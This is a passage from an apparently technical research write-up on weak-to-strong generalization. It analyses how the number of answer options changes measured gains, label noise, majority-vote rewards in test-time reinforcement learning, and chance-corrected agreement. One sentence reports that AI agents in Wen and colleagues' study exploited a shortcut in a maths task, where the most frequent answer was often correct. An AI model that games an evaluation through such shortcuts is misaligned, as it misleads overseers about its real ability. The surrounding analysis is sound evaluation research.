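A two-answer test can also have unequal floors if one answer is more common. Suppose that 70% of the statements in a true/false test are true, including 70% of those on which each model has to guess. The supervisor answers 40% of the items correctly without guessing and guesses "true" and "false" equally often on the rest, for an accuracy of 0.70. The student also answers 40% correctly without guessing, but it has learned that "true" is more common and always guesses "true", which raises its accuracy to 0.82. A ceiling model that answers 80% correctly without guessing and guesses "true" on the rest scores 0.94. PGR is 0.5, although the student's only gain over the supervisor comes from learning which label is more common. On a balanced test, the three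 accuracies would be 0.70, 0.70 and 0.90, and PGR would be 0.

The student could plausibly learn this from weak labels. In the example, the supervisor labels 58% of statements true, so its labels are still imbalanced, but less so.

Burns and colleagues prevented most of this when they prepared their language tasks. They aimed to keep equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each question, because turning a five-option question into five true/false items would produce one true item and four false ones. Where one label still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped items at random until both labels were equally common. They also balanced the test sets.

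A test with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions overall can still be unbalanced within subsets of problems. If most solutions to hard problems are wrong and most solutions to easy ones are right, a model can score above 50% by judging difficulty alone. Wen and colleagues therefore balanced the labels of their coding task at every difficulty level. Their AI agents still found a shortcut in the mathematics task, where the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one.

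Balanced labels also helped one of the training methods. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues turns the student's own probabilities into firm yes-or-no targets, using a cutoff that puts half of each batch on each side and so builds the known 50–50 split into training. This adjustment made little difference for most tasks and pairs of models, but it improved results significantly in a few settings. Burns and colleagues report that confidence losses did badly without it or on highly unbalanced data, and they consider it practical only for tasks with few possible answers. Some of the PGR gained with this method may therefore depend on having few, evenly distributed answers, and correcting the accuracies for chance would not remove that advantage.

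## Scoring the same models with two answers and with many

The supervisor, student and ceiling trained in a weak-to-strong experiment can each be tested on judging single answers true or false and on picking one answer from a list. If PGR differs between the two tests of the same models, the difference must come from the test format, not from any effect of the answer space on training.

### Splitting a question into true/false items

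*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* pairs each question with each of its candidate answers. After balancing, a five-option question keeps only its right answer and one wrong one. The model sees one candidate at a time and returns a probability that the candidate is right.

An experimenter could restore the three discarded options and, without retraining, have each trained model rate all five, counting the highest-rated option as its answer.

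How well would the models do? Take a judge that is right on 80% of true/false items and whose errors on different options are independent. On a ten-option question, it accepts the right answer with probability 0.8 and each of the nine wrong answers with probability 0.2, so it accepts 1.8 wrong answers on average. Suppose it chooses at random among the answers it accepted, or among all ten if it accepted none. It then picks the right answer about 36% of the time. For a judge with true/false accuracy a, the general formula is

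accuracy = a(1 − aᴷ) / [K(1 − a)] + (1 − a)aᴷ⁻¹ / K

The first term covers questions where the judge accepts the right answer, and the second covers questions where it accepts no answer. With K = 2, the formula reduces to a.

| Options | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
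| 100 | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.25 |

On true/false items, the student's improvement from 70% to 80% adds as much to the score as the remaining improvement from 80% to 90% would. On a list of ten answers, the student's improvement adds 13 points and the remaining one would add 23, because going from 80% to 90% halves the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one.

### Luce's choice rule

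The accept-or-reject judge is crude because it treats a barely acceptable answer like an obviously right one. A more general calculation uses a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Each option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. The softmax formula, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities, has the same form.

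Give every wrong option a strength of 1 and the right one a strength of v. Then

accuracy = v / (v + K − 1)

With two options, v is the odds of being right, so a model that is right 75% of the time has v = 3. If v stays the same when the list grows, the difference between student and supervisor is

s − w = (K − 1)(vₛ − v_w) / [(vₛ + K − 1)(v_w + K − 1)]

The difference between ceiling and supervisor has the same form, with v_c in place of vₛ. Dividing one by the other gives

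PGR = [(vₛ − v_w) / (v_c − v_w)] × [(v_c + K − 1) / (vₛ + K − 1)]

Only the second factor depends on K. When the student is weaker than the ceiling, this factor is above 1 and shrinks towards 1 as K grows, so a positive PGR falls and a negative PGR rises towards zero. When the student is stronger than the ceiling, PGR is above 1 and rises with K. As K becomes very large, PGR approaches the first factor, which is the share of the gap in strength that the student has closed.

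| Options | Supervisor, v = 3 | Student, v = 6 | Ceiling, v = 18 | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The ceiling is three times as strong as the student, but with two options its accuracy is only 9 points higher, because the student is already near the top of the scale. With ten options, its accuracy is 27 points higher.

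### Normal noise instead of Luce's rule

Luce's rule is only one way to extend results from two options to many. In the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's older theory, each option's score is a fixed value plus normally distributed noise, and the chooser takes the option with the highest score. Luce's rule corresponds to double exponential noise instead. Yellott (1977) explains in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that the two theories make almost identical predictions for pairs but are not equivalent for larger sets. We therefore can't use two-answer data to decide which theory to apply to a long list.

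Signal detection research uses the normal-distribution version. In a typical experiment, a listener hears M intervals of noise and says which one also contained a tone. The tone's strength, d′, is the difference between the average scores with and without the tone, in standard deviations of the noise. *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals* (Green and Dai, 1991) shows that the chance of picking the right interval is close to Φ((d′ − m)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m and σ depend only on M. For M = 8, m is about 1.35 and σ about 1.18.

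Accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% on pairs correspond to d′ values of 0.74, 1.19 and 1.81. With eight options, the same models would score about 30%, 45% and 65%, which gives a PGR of 0.41. All three methods below start from these pair accuracies.

| Options | PGR, accept or reject | PGR, Luce's rule | PGR, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
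| 100 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

PGR falls in all three cases. With normal noise, it falls more slowly at first but further on very long lists, where the right answer has to outscore all 999 wrong ones.

On a true/false item, a model judges one answer from a single noisy score, while a model choosing between two answers can compare two scores. If the noise is normally distributed and the cutoff is unbiased, models that are right on 70%, 80% and 90% of single answers would be right on 77.1%, 88.3% and 96.5% of choices between a right and a wrong answer. PGR would therefore rise from 0.50 on true/false items to 0.58 on pairs, then fall to about 0.52 with four options, 0.47 with eight and 0.31 with a hundred. So if the experimenter uses the models' graded ratings, going from true/false items to an ordinary four-option test might barely change PGR, or even raise it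 slightly, and large reductions would need longer lists of options.

### Wrong options are not equally tempting

All these calculations treat the wrong options as interchangeable, which real ones are not. Using 189 language models and 31,554 questions, *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a statistical model of which option each language model picks predicted unseen answers better than statistical models that used only whether each answer was right or wrong.

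Luce's rule can handle this by replacing K − 1 with the total strength of the wrong options. Suppose one wrong answer has a strength of 1 and eight others have 0.05 each. Their total is 1.4, so the ten-option question behaves like one with 2.4 equally tempting options. For strengths of 3, 6 and 18, PGR would be 0.52, close to the two-answer value of 0.54 and above the 0.36 for ten equally tempting options.

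Something similar may have happened when *MMLU-Pro* (2024) expanded MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge, from four options to ten. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, the scores expected from guessing among 2.6 and 2.4 options. The longer lists were therefore no harder for a model that exploits cues in the options. Chandak and colleagues suspect the cause is the extra options, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote. They also caution that a model that can see the question need not rely on these cues.

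The difficulty of the wrong options can matter more than their number. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, had five models find the one misspelled sentence in a list of Korean sentences. They used the same 30 misspelled sentences but took the correct sentences around them from either an easy pool or a full pool that included harder ones. A.X-4.0 found the misspelled sentence 95.1% of the time in lists of 100 when the correct sentences came from the easy pool, but 89.0% of the time in lists of four when they came from the full pool. Both Gemini models also did slightly better on the long easy lists than on the short mixed ones.

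### Errors on the same question go together

The accept-or-reject calculation also assumes that a judge's errors on different options are independent. At the other extreme, a judge could get all ten options right when it understands the question and all ten wrong when it misunderstands it. A judge that is right on 80% of true/false items would then also choose correctly on 80% of ten-option questions, and the PGR would stay at 0.50 whatever the value of K. Real models presumably fall between these extremes.

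Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tried a version of the reverse step. Four models rated each option separately from 0 to 100, and the highest-rated option counted as the answer. This did not consistently improve accuracy over showing all the options together. Many ratings tied, especially for the weaker models. On MMLU, the tie-break decided whether the answer was correct on 4.9% of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. A supervisor that rates this coarsely would lose more accuracy than its ceiling would when single judgments are turned into a choice. Fine-tuned classifiers produce probabilities with much smaller gradations, so ties should be rare in the weak-to-strong case.

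Some questions don't work when split into true/false items, because an option such as "all of the above" is close to meaningless without the rest of the list. On 78 questions with options like this, models scored 12 to 23 points lower when they rated each option separately than when they chose one directly.

Separate judgments also did worse in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), which tested whether three models built for choosing from lists could find every correct option. Asking a yes/no question about each option reduced the share of lists the models got exactly right in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The study also found a violation of Luce's rule, because identical copies of a correct option received different probabilities depending partly on their position. Position also affected Llama's choices in Hanna and Feng's tests. When they rotated the options, Llama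 changed its choice at least once on 55% of MMLU questions.

### Some questions are harder than others

Two students can have the same true/false accuracy but very different accuracies when there are more options. A student that is right with probability 0.8 on every true/false question has v = 4, and under Luce's rule it would pick the right one of ten options 31% of the time. A student that always answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses on the rest also scores 80% with two options, but it scores 64% with ten. If all three models were like the second student, PGR would be the same for every K, as in the know-or-guess model. So the fall in PGR depends on whether training improved the student's odds a little on every question or taught it the answers to some questions.

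Lee and Son's results can test this, because they scored the same models with four options and with a hundred. The table uses the full pool. Its predictions come from applying Luce's rule to each model's four-option accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, 4 options | Predicted, 100 options | Actual, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 72% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 52% | 72% |
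| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6% | 27% | 21% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 20% | 57% |
| EXAONE-4.0 | 81.2% | 12% | 14% |

The rule predicted too steep a fall for four of the five models, which unequal difficulty can explain. If Luce's rule holds for each question but some questions are much easier than others, average accuracy on a long list will always be higher than the rule predicts from average accuracy on a short one. Lee and Son found large differences between the 30 target sentences.

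Unequal difficulty can't explain why HyperCLOVAX-Think did worse than predicted. On lists of 100, it chose about 71% of its answers from the first 20 positions. EXAONE-4.0 showed a similar position bias. Lee and Son tested the effect of prompt length by adding irrelevant text to shorter lists. They concluded that for most models, length was a minor factor compared with the difficulty of telling so many similar sentences apart.

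### Adding options to real tests

None of these five models supervised another, but the PGR formula can be applied to any three accuracies. The five models form ten possible trios, and in each we treat the models as supervisor, student and ceiling in order of their four-option accuracy. Increasing the options from four to a hundred lowers PGR in six trios and raises it in four. With A.X-4.0, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, PGR falls from 0.85 to 0.52. With EXAONE-4.0, A.X-4.0 and Gemini 3 Pro, it rises from 0.44 to 0.59, because EXAONE-4.0 loses so much accuracy on the long lists. These models come from several developers and fail in different ways. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the student and ceiling start from the same pretrained model, so they are more likely to share habits such as favouring early positions, and their scores may follow the choice rule more closely.

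*MMLU-Pro* is less useful as a test of the effect of K. It separated models better than MMLU did, but its designers also added harder questions and removed trivial and faulty ones when they added options.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) keeps the same questions but pools the answer options of several, so a model has to match each question to its answer in the combined list. Every model lost accuracy on every benchmark. On three image and video tests, each pool combined three questions and held 12, 15 or 30 options. If the model that scored worst on each test under ordinary multiple choice is treated as the supervisor and the one that scored best as the ceiling, pooling lowers the PGR of the other four models in nine of the twelve cases. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, Qwen3-VL-8B's PGR falls from 0.34 to 0.13. These results fit the predicted direction, but the evidence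 is modest because the same six models appear in all three tests and some of the differences are small. Many of the added options are also probably easy to dismiss, since they belong to other questions.

More options can also make little difference, particularly in arithmetic. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared versions of the same GSM8K problems with five and eleven options. The change made no significant difference for GPT-4o or the Llama models. For the other models, accuracy was higher with five options in four of twelve comparisons. If a model calculates the answer before choosing an option, six more wrong options should have little effect.

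### Removing the list

A list of options can give a model considerable help that it wouldn't have when answering freely. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gave models identical problems with and without options. Models often reached the same wrong value both times but, when options were listed, picked the nearest one and got credit for it. In the clearest cases, they wrote that their result was not among the options. A student that did this would have a high repair rate on the multiple-choice test without being able to do the calculation.

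Chandak and colleagues compared formats on several benchmarks. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, they kept the questions that could be answered without a list of options. Accuracy on these fell by over 20% across models when the options were removed. They also had Qwen2.5-7B answer hard competition problems both freely and by judging each option separately, with credit only if it judged every option on a problem correctly. Accuracy was about 52% and 50%, but the model often succeeded on different problems in the two formats. Agreement between the two sets of results was only 0.43 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Similar scores in two formats therefore don't mean that a model can produce the answers it can recognise.

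Open questions are not always harder than multiple-choice ones. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six medical cases, each written once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open one. The verdicts differed in 16 of the 42 pairs, with the model passing only the open version in ten and only the multiple-choice version in six. With six cases, this split is compatible with no overall difference in difficulty.

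Studies that compare answer formats often test whether the format changes the ranking of models. Chandak and colleagues found that it did, with some models tuned for conversation moving up when they answered freely. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that six models kept the same order on news questions with five options and with none, and presents this as a sign that its comparisons between models are robust. That is reasonable for a ranking, but PGR also depends on the distances between scores. Under Luce's rule, models with strengths of 3, 6 and 18 stay in the same order as the list of answers grows, but the student's PGR falls from 0.54 to 0.22.

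## Learning from wrong labels when there are more possible answers

The number of possible answers affects training as well as testing. Having more answers makes it harder for a student to replace a wrong answer with the right one, but it can also make wrong training labels less harmful. On a two-answer task, all of the supervisor's mistakes on one kind of question give the same wrong answer. With ten possible answers, the mistakes can be spread across nine wrong answers, so the right answer may still be the most common label even if the supervisor is usually wrong.

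### When the right answer is still the most common label

Suppose a supervisor sorts photographs of dogs into ten breeds and labels 40% of the beagles correctly. If it spreads its errors evenly, each of the nine other breeds gets under 7% of the beagles. A student that groups beagles together by appearance, but can't predict which ones are mislabeled, will learn these frequencies, because training rewards it for matching its probabilities to how often each label occurs. Its most probable answer for a new beagle is therefore "beagle", so it gets nearly every beagle right even though its supervisor got most of them wrong.

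In general, if the supervisor has accuracy w on some kind of question and spreads its errors evenly, each wrong answer receives (1 − w)/(K − 1) of the labels. The right answer is the plurality answer if

w > (1 − w) / (K − 1)

which simplifies to w > 1/K. The supervisor's error rate can therefore approach (K − 1)/K before the right answer loses its lead. That limit is 50% for two answers, 75% for four and 90% for ten.

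The advantage depends on the wrong labels being spread evenly. If the supervisor labels 45% of the beagles as basset hounds and spreads only 15% over the other breeds, the student learns to call beagles basset hounds. The right answer is the most common label only if w is greater than the share of labels that goes to the most common wrong answer. With two possible answers, that share is always 1 − w, the largest it can be. With more answers it can be smaller, but real wrong answers are rarely equally tempting, as Fei and colleagues found for multiple-choice tests.

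The student also needs enough examples. By Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), if independent voters choosing between two answers are each right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives a bound for a model that answers the same two-answer question n times and is right with probability a. The chance that the majority of its answers differs from the answer it favours in the long run is at most exp(−2n(a − ½)²). If a is below one half, the long-run favourite is the wrong answer, so more votes make the majority more consistently wrong.

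A less accurate supervisor can provide more useful labels when there are more possible answers. Suppose there are 25 independent labels for the same kind of question. With two possible answers and labels that are each right with probability 0.6, the majority answer is right 85% of the time. With ten possible answers and labels that are each right with probability 0.4, the plurality answer is right about 98% of the time if errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers.

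A supervisor is usually better at some kinds of question than at others. Suppose it is right on 90% of the easier half of the questions and 40% of the harder half, and that the student has plenty of examples and always learns the most common label for each kind. With a ceiling of 100%, the results are:

| Possible answers | Most common label on the harder half | Supervisor | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
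| 2 | Wrong, 60% of labels | 0.65 | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| 10, errors spread evenly | Right, 40% of labels | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10, one wrong answer gets 45% | Wrong, 45% of labels | 0.65 | 0.50 | −0.43 |

The supervisor's accuracy is the same in all three rows. A two-answer experiment would greatly understate how much this student could learn from a supervisor whose errors scatter over ten answers, but not how much it could learn from one whose errors mostly fall on the same wrong answer.

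Scattered wrong answers don't help if the student can predict them. In the problem about John's roommates, the supervisor ignored the word "twice". A supervisor that always does this will give a different wrong number on every such problem, so no single number will be common among its errors. But the student can learn to ignore "twice" too, and so reproduce all of these errors. For free-form answers, the right method therefore has to be more common than any wrong method the student could learn. This is a stricter condition than having no common wrong number.

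### Errors that a student can imitate

Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of errors matters while keeping K at two. They took the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained linear classifiers on them as supervisors and students. Each supervisor used only the first part of the feature list. Its students used at least as much of the list, so they could reproduce its answers exactly. The supervisors learned from 10,000 true labels and labelled another 13,000 questions for the students.

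The students improved little on these supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied many of the errors. Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped true labels until they were exactly as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these became much more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the experimenters randomly flipped some of one supervisor's labels, and the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, filtering out the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

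The pattern of errors also mattered when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole models. They flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest, those on which the ceiling model was least confident, or those it got right most confidently. PGR varied widely between these sets of labels, although all were equally accurate. Students learned the errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training.

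In the most extreme test, the question itself included the supervisor's verdict, so the student could match its training labels just by repeating what it read. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it fell to 0.046, with a margin of 0.108, from about 0.8.

The size of the answer space never changed, so it can't explain these differences. An experimenter comparing PGR on a two-answer task and a ten-answer task would therefore need the supervisor's errors to be about equally easy to imitate on both. Otherwise, a difference in how predictable the errors are could look like an effect of K.

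Errors spread evenly over many answers are the counterpart of random flips, which Burns and colleagues warn are a poor model of human mistakes. People often share misconceptions, which a capable student could learn. Adding noise to a real supervisor's labels doesn't remove such errors. When Burns and colleagues added noise, the labels became harder for students to imitate, especially early in training, but the students ended up no more accurate.

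### What theorems cover more than two answers

Lang and colleagues prove a bound on how well a student can correct its supervisor with any number of possible answers, which they call classes. The bound assumes a property called *expansion*. Each question has neighbours, such as its close paraphrases, and a student is stable on a question if it gives all the neighbours the same answer. Within one class, let p be the share of correctly labelled questions on which a student is both right and stable. Expansion with strength x means that the neighbours of the questions in that share include more than a share xp of the class's mislabelled questions. This must hold for every student that training could produce, whenever p is above some minimum q.

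With p = 0.9 and x = 0.85, for example, more than 76% of the mislabelled questions are neighbours of a question that the student gets right and on which it is stable. The student must give each of them the same answer as that neighbour, which is the right one, so it corrects the supervisor's error. This step works for any K, and it guarantees that the student corrects these errors as well as detecting them.

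In practice, an experimenter without true labels can't observe p, only how well the student fits the weak labels. The full bound for one class is therefore

student's error ≤ 2αz / (1 − 2α) + e + α(1 − 3x/2)

where α is the supervisor's error rate in the class, e is the share of questions on which the student disagrees with the supervisor, and z is the share on which the student is unstable. The bound requires q to be below ¾(1 − 2α). It also requires the student to disagree with the supervisor or be unstable on no more than (1 − α + 3xα)/4 of the questions. If the student is stable everywhere, the bound guarantees an improvement whenever e is less than 1.5xα.

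Lang and colleagues computed a tighter version of the bound for their film reviews. For negative reviews, it limited the student's error rate to 5%, less than half the supervisor's. For positive reviews, the bound was 37%, which is above the supervisor's error rate, and the student did slightly worse than its supervisor.

The theorem requires α to be below one half in every class, however many classes there are. The supervisor that mislabels 60% of beagles fails this condition, even if its errors are spread so evenly that a student could easily learn the right label. So the theorem allows for many answers but doesn't cover cases where having many answers makes a low-accuracy supervisor useful. The bound is also the same whether the supervisor's wrong labels are scattered or all fall on one answer.

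*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a supervisor that is barely better than guessing. The supervisor and the student are both linear classifiers on normally distributed random features. A small group of features varies more than the rest, and one feature in that group determines the true label. The supervisor learns from n true labels, then produces a larger number of labels, nᵘ, for the student.

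The result depends on how strongly the features favour the right pattern. Suppose the student has n^D features, of which n^b are favoured, and each favoured feature accounts for a fraction n^(−a) of the total variance. Let a′ be the supervisor's value of a, and define

M = min(1 − b, D + 1 − 2a)

On two-answer tasks, as n grows, the student's error goes to zero if u > a′ − M and to one half if u < a′ − M. The theorem also assumes that u < a, a′ > 1, and u is below a further limit. With a′ = 1.5 and M = 0.4, for instance, the student needs more than about n^1.1 weak labels. A larger a′ means the favoured features are fainter for the supervisor, so the student needs more labels to find the pattern behind them.

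A student can thus become almost perfect by learning from almost random labels. Wu and Sahai's student can represent the supervisor's answers exactly, so they rule out the explanation that the errors are independent noise.

They prove the same result for *multilabel* tasks, where each example has a separate yes-or-no label for each class, by treating each task as many two-answer problems. They expect a similar result for ordinary multiclass tasks, where each example has one right label, but do not prove it. The supervisor's accuracy would then be on the order of 1/K. If errors are spread evenly, this is also where the right answer stops being the most common label.

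The one-label case is harder because each class gets fewer examples. If 10,000 training examples are divided evenly, each class has 1,000 when there are ten classes but only ten when there are 1,000. Subramanian, Arya and Sahai (2022), in *Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, calculated the effect for true labels in the same kind of linear model. With K classes, the part of the true pattern that survives training shrinks by a factor of K, while the interference from irrelevant features shrinks only by a factor of √K. The ratio of signal to noise therefore falls by a factor of √K, so going from ten classes to 1,000 would cut it to a tenth.

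Wu and Sahai use this to derive a limit on the number of classes, K. If K grows in proportion to nᵗ, a strong model trained on n true labels approaches perfect accuracy when t < M and does little better than guessing when t > M. With M = 0.4, a training set 1,000 times as large would support only about 16 times as many classes.

This doesn't necessarily lower PGR, because labels that carry less information hurt the ceiling as well as the student. The student can even outperform the ceiling. Wu and Sahai argue that weak multilabels can be enough for a student to succeed on a multiclass task when the same number of true single labels would not be, because the multilabels, though less accurate, give information about every class. They see a likely connection with soft labels, which give a probability for each answer. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their language tasks but not for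 chess, so the two settings differ in how much information each label gives the student as well as in the number of possible answers.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, do prove a result for one-label multiclass tasks, but it concerns cross-entropy instead of accuracy. Cross-entropy is a loss that is high when a model gives the true answer a low probability. Their student combines the predictions of H simple classifiers built on the strong model's features. If its training succeeds,

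student's loss ≤ supervisor's loss − misfit + O(√(K/H))

The misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from student to supervisor, which measures how much their probabilities differ. Ignoring the last term, the student's gain is at least as large as the misfit.

This holds only if one of the simple classifiers can represent the true answers exactly and training uses the divergence in the reverse of its usual order. Ordinary training penalizes a student most for giving a low probability to an answer the supervisor considers likely, whereas the reversed version penalizes it most for giving a high probability to an answer the supervisor considers unlikely.

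K matters only through the last term, which comes from using a limited number of classifiers. In simulations with 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes and H = 100, gain and misfit were nearly equal, though the match was noisier with 100 classes. On most real datasets, adding classifiers brought gain and misfit closer together. ImageNet was the exception, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspect that its 1,000 classes are the reason. With all else equal, the last term is about 22 times as large for 1,000 classes as for two.

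A lower loss doesn't guarantee more right answers. If a student raises the probability of the right answer from 0.05 to 0.30 while a wrong answer stays at 0.45, its loss on that question falls from 3.0 to 1.2, but its answer is still wrong. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that their theorem doesn't guarantee anything about accuracy, although accuracy rose along with misfit on both their image datasets. The theorem therefore doesn't give a lower limit for PGR calculated from accuracies.

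### Rewards from a wrong reference answer

In reinforcement learning on short-answer questions, the model attempts each question several times. Often, an attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. A weak supervisor could provide the reference answers, but some would be wrong.

With two possible answers, a wrong reference reverses every reward, so right attempts earn 0 and wrong ones earn 1. With more possible answers, a wrong attempt that differs from the wrong reference still earns 0, as it should. Only right attempts and those that match the reference get the wrong reward. If 10% of attempts are right and 15% match the wrong reference, the other 75% are rewarded correctly.

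*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why a model can improve without an outside supervisor. In its method, test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each unlabelled question 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the reference. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

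At the start of training, only 37% of the references were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were so scattered that its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its attempts, and most wrong attempts did not match the wrong reference and were correctly marked wrong. A right reference makes every reward correct, so the rewards based on wrong references must have been correct about 87% of the time, which is consistent with this scatter. On a test with only two possible answers, a wrong reference would make every reward wrong, so only 37% of the rewards would be right.

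The same experiment shows the plurality effect in a real model. The model was correct on about 13% of its attempts, but its most common answer was correct on 37% of the questions.

The 92% figure overstates how useful the rewards were. The model was wrong on about 87% of its attempts, so giving every attempt a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught it nothing. Which answers earn a 1 matters more. When the reference answer is wrong, only that wrong answer earns a 1, however large K is, and the right answer gets a 0 like all the others. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same question, so it pushes the model towards the wrong reference and away from every other answer, including the right one.

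*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how each update makes a popular wrong answer more popular, and so more likely to remain the reference answer for the next update. It also reports that the share of questions with a wrong plurality answer rises sharply with difficulty.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training. Across three models and two mathematics benchmarks, the models got worse on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Most of the overall gain came from more consistent success on problems the models could already solve. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, declined the most. It got worse on 53.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, even though its overall accuracy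 held steady or rose slightly. Among the problems it finally got wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the last third. Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of the problems, got worse on only 0.8%.

These free-form problems have practically unlimited possible answers, yet a wrong answer can still take over. A large answer space helps the right answer win the vote, but once a wrong answer has won, the model settles on it, and the scattered errors that made the early rewards so accurate disappear.

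The model can't detect the problem from its own votes, since a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that correcting such a majority generally takes outside supervision. *TRUER* (2026) provides this supervision by training a separate model on labelled problems from another dataset to correct the rewards. The training emphasizes cases where the majority is wrong or a minority is right. Lin and colleagues instead try to keep the right answer among those the model gives. Part of their method gives a small reward to any runner-up with at least a quarter of the votes while the most common answer is still changing. For Llama-3.2-3B, the full method cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

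Zuo and colleagues also tested six models on the four-option questions of GPQA-Diamond. Their accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points, compared with gains of 5.4 to 27.3 points on AIME. This is what we would expect if wrong references do more harm when there are fewer possible answers. However, five of the six models started between 25% and 33% on GPQA-Diamond, not far above chance, so they may have had too little relevant knowledge to build on. Zuo and colleagues found that a lack of prior knowledge limits the method on mathematics too. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest.

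References from a weak supervisor could do less harm than the model's own plurality answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, the reference is always an answer that the model gives often, so some attempts earn rewards even when the reference is wrong. A stronger student may never make its supervisor's mistake. If the reference for the roommate problem is 15 and none of the student's attempts gives 15, every attempt earns the same reward of 0, so the student learns nothing from the problem. On a true/false item, any student that sometimes answers incorrectly will match a wrong reference and earn a reward for it. How much a large answer space protects the student therefore depends on how often the student and its supervisor make the same mistake.

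## Measuring agreement between student and supervisor beyond chance

A student and its supervisor can give the same wrong answer without the student having copied it. If a question has only two possible answers, they always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A given level of raw agreement is therefore stronger evidence of copying when there are more possible answers, so comparing tasks requires an estimate of how much agreement would occur by chance.

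### Chance agreement

Suppose the student's errors fall on questions independently of the supervisor's. Both models are then right on a share ws of the questions and both wrong on (1 − w)(1 − s). If all wrong answers are equally popular, two wrong models pick the same one with probability 1/(K − 1), so

chance agreement = ws + (1 − w)(1 − s) / (K − 1)

With a supervisor accuracy of w = 0.70 and a student accuracy of s = 0.80, chance agreement is 0.62 when there are two possible answers and 0.567 when there are ten. The difference is small because the two models would both be wrong by chance on only 6% of questions. With accuracies of 0.55 and 0.60, chance agreement is 0.51 for two answers and 0.35 for ten.

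The usual correction divides the agreement above chance by the most there could be:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Corrected agreement is 0 for independent errors and 1 for models that always agree. If models with accuracies of 0.70 and 0.80 agree on 75% of questions, corrected agreement is 0.34 with two answer options and 0.42 with ten.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to interpret these numbers. It describes a model that copies another's answers on a random share of questions and answers the rest independently. Corrected agreement equals the share copied if the two models are equally accurate, but the share needs an adjustment if their accuracies differ. In the example, a student would reach 75% agreement on a two-answer task by copying 31% of its answers from the supervisor and getting 84% of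 the others right. With ten possible answers, it would have to copy 37%.

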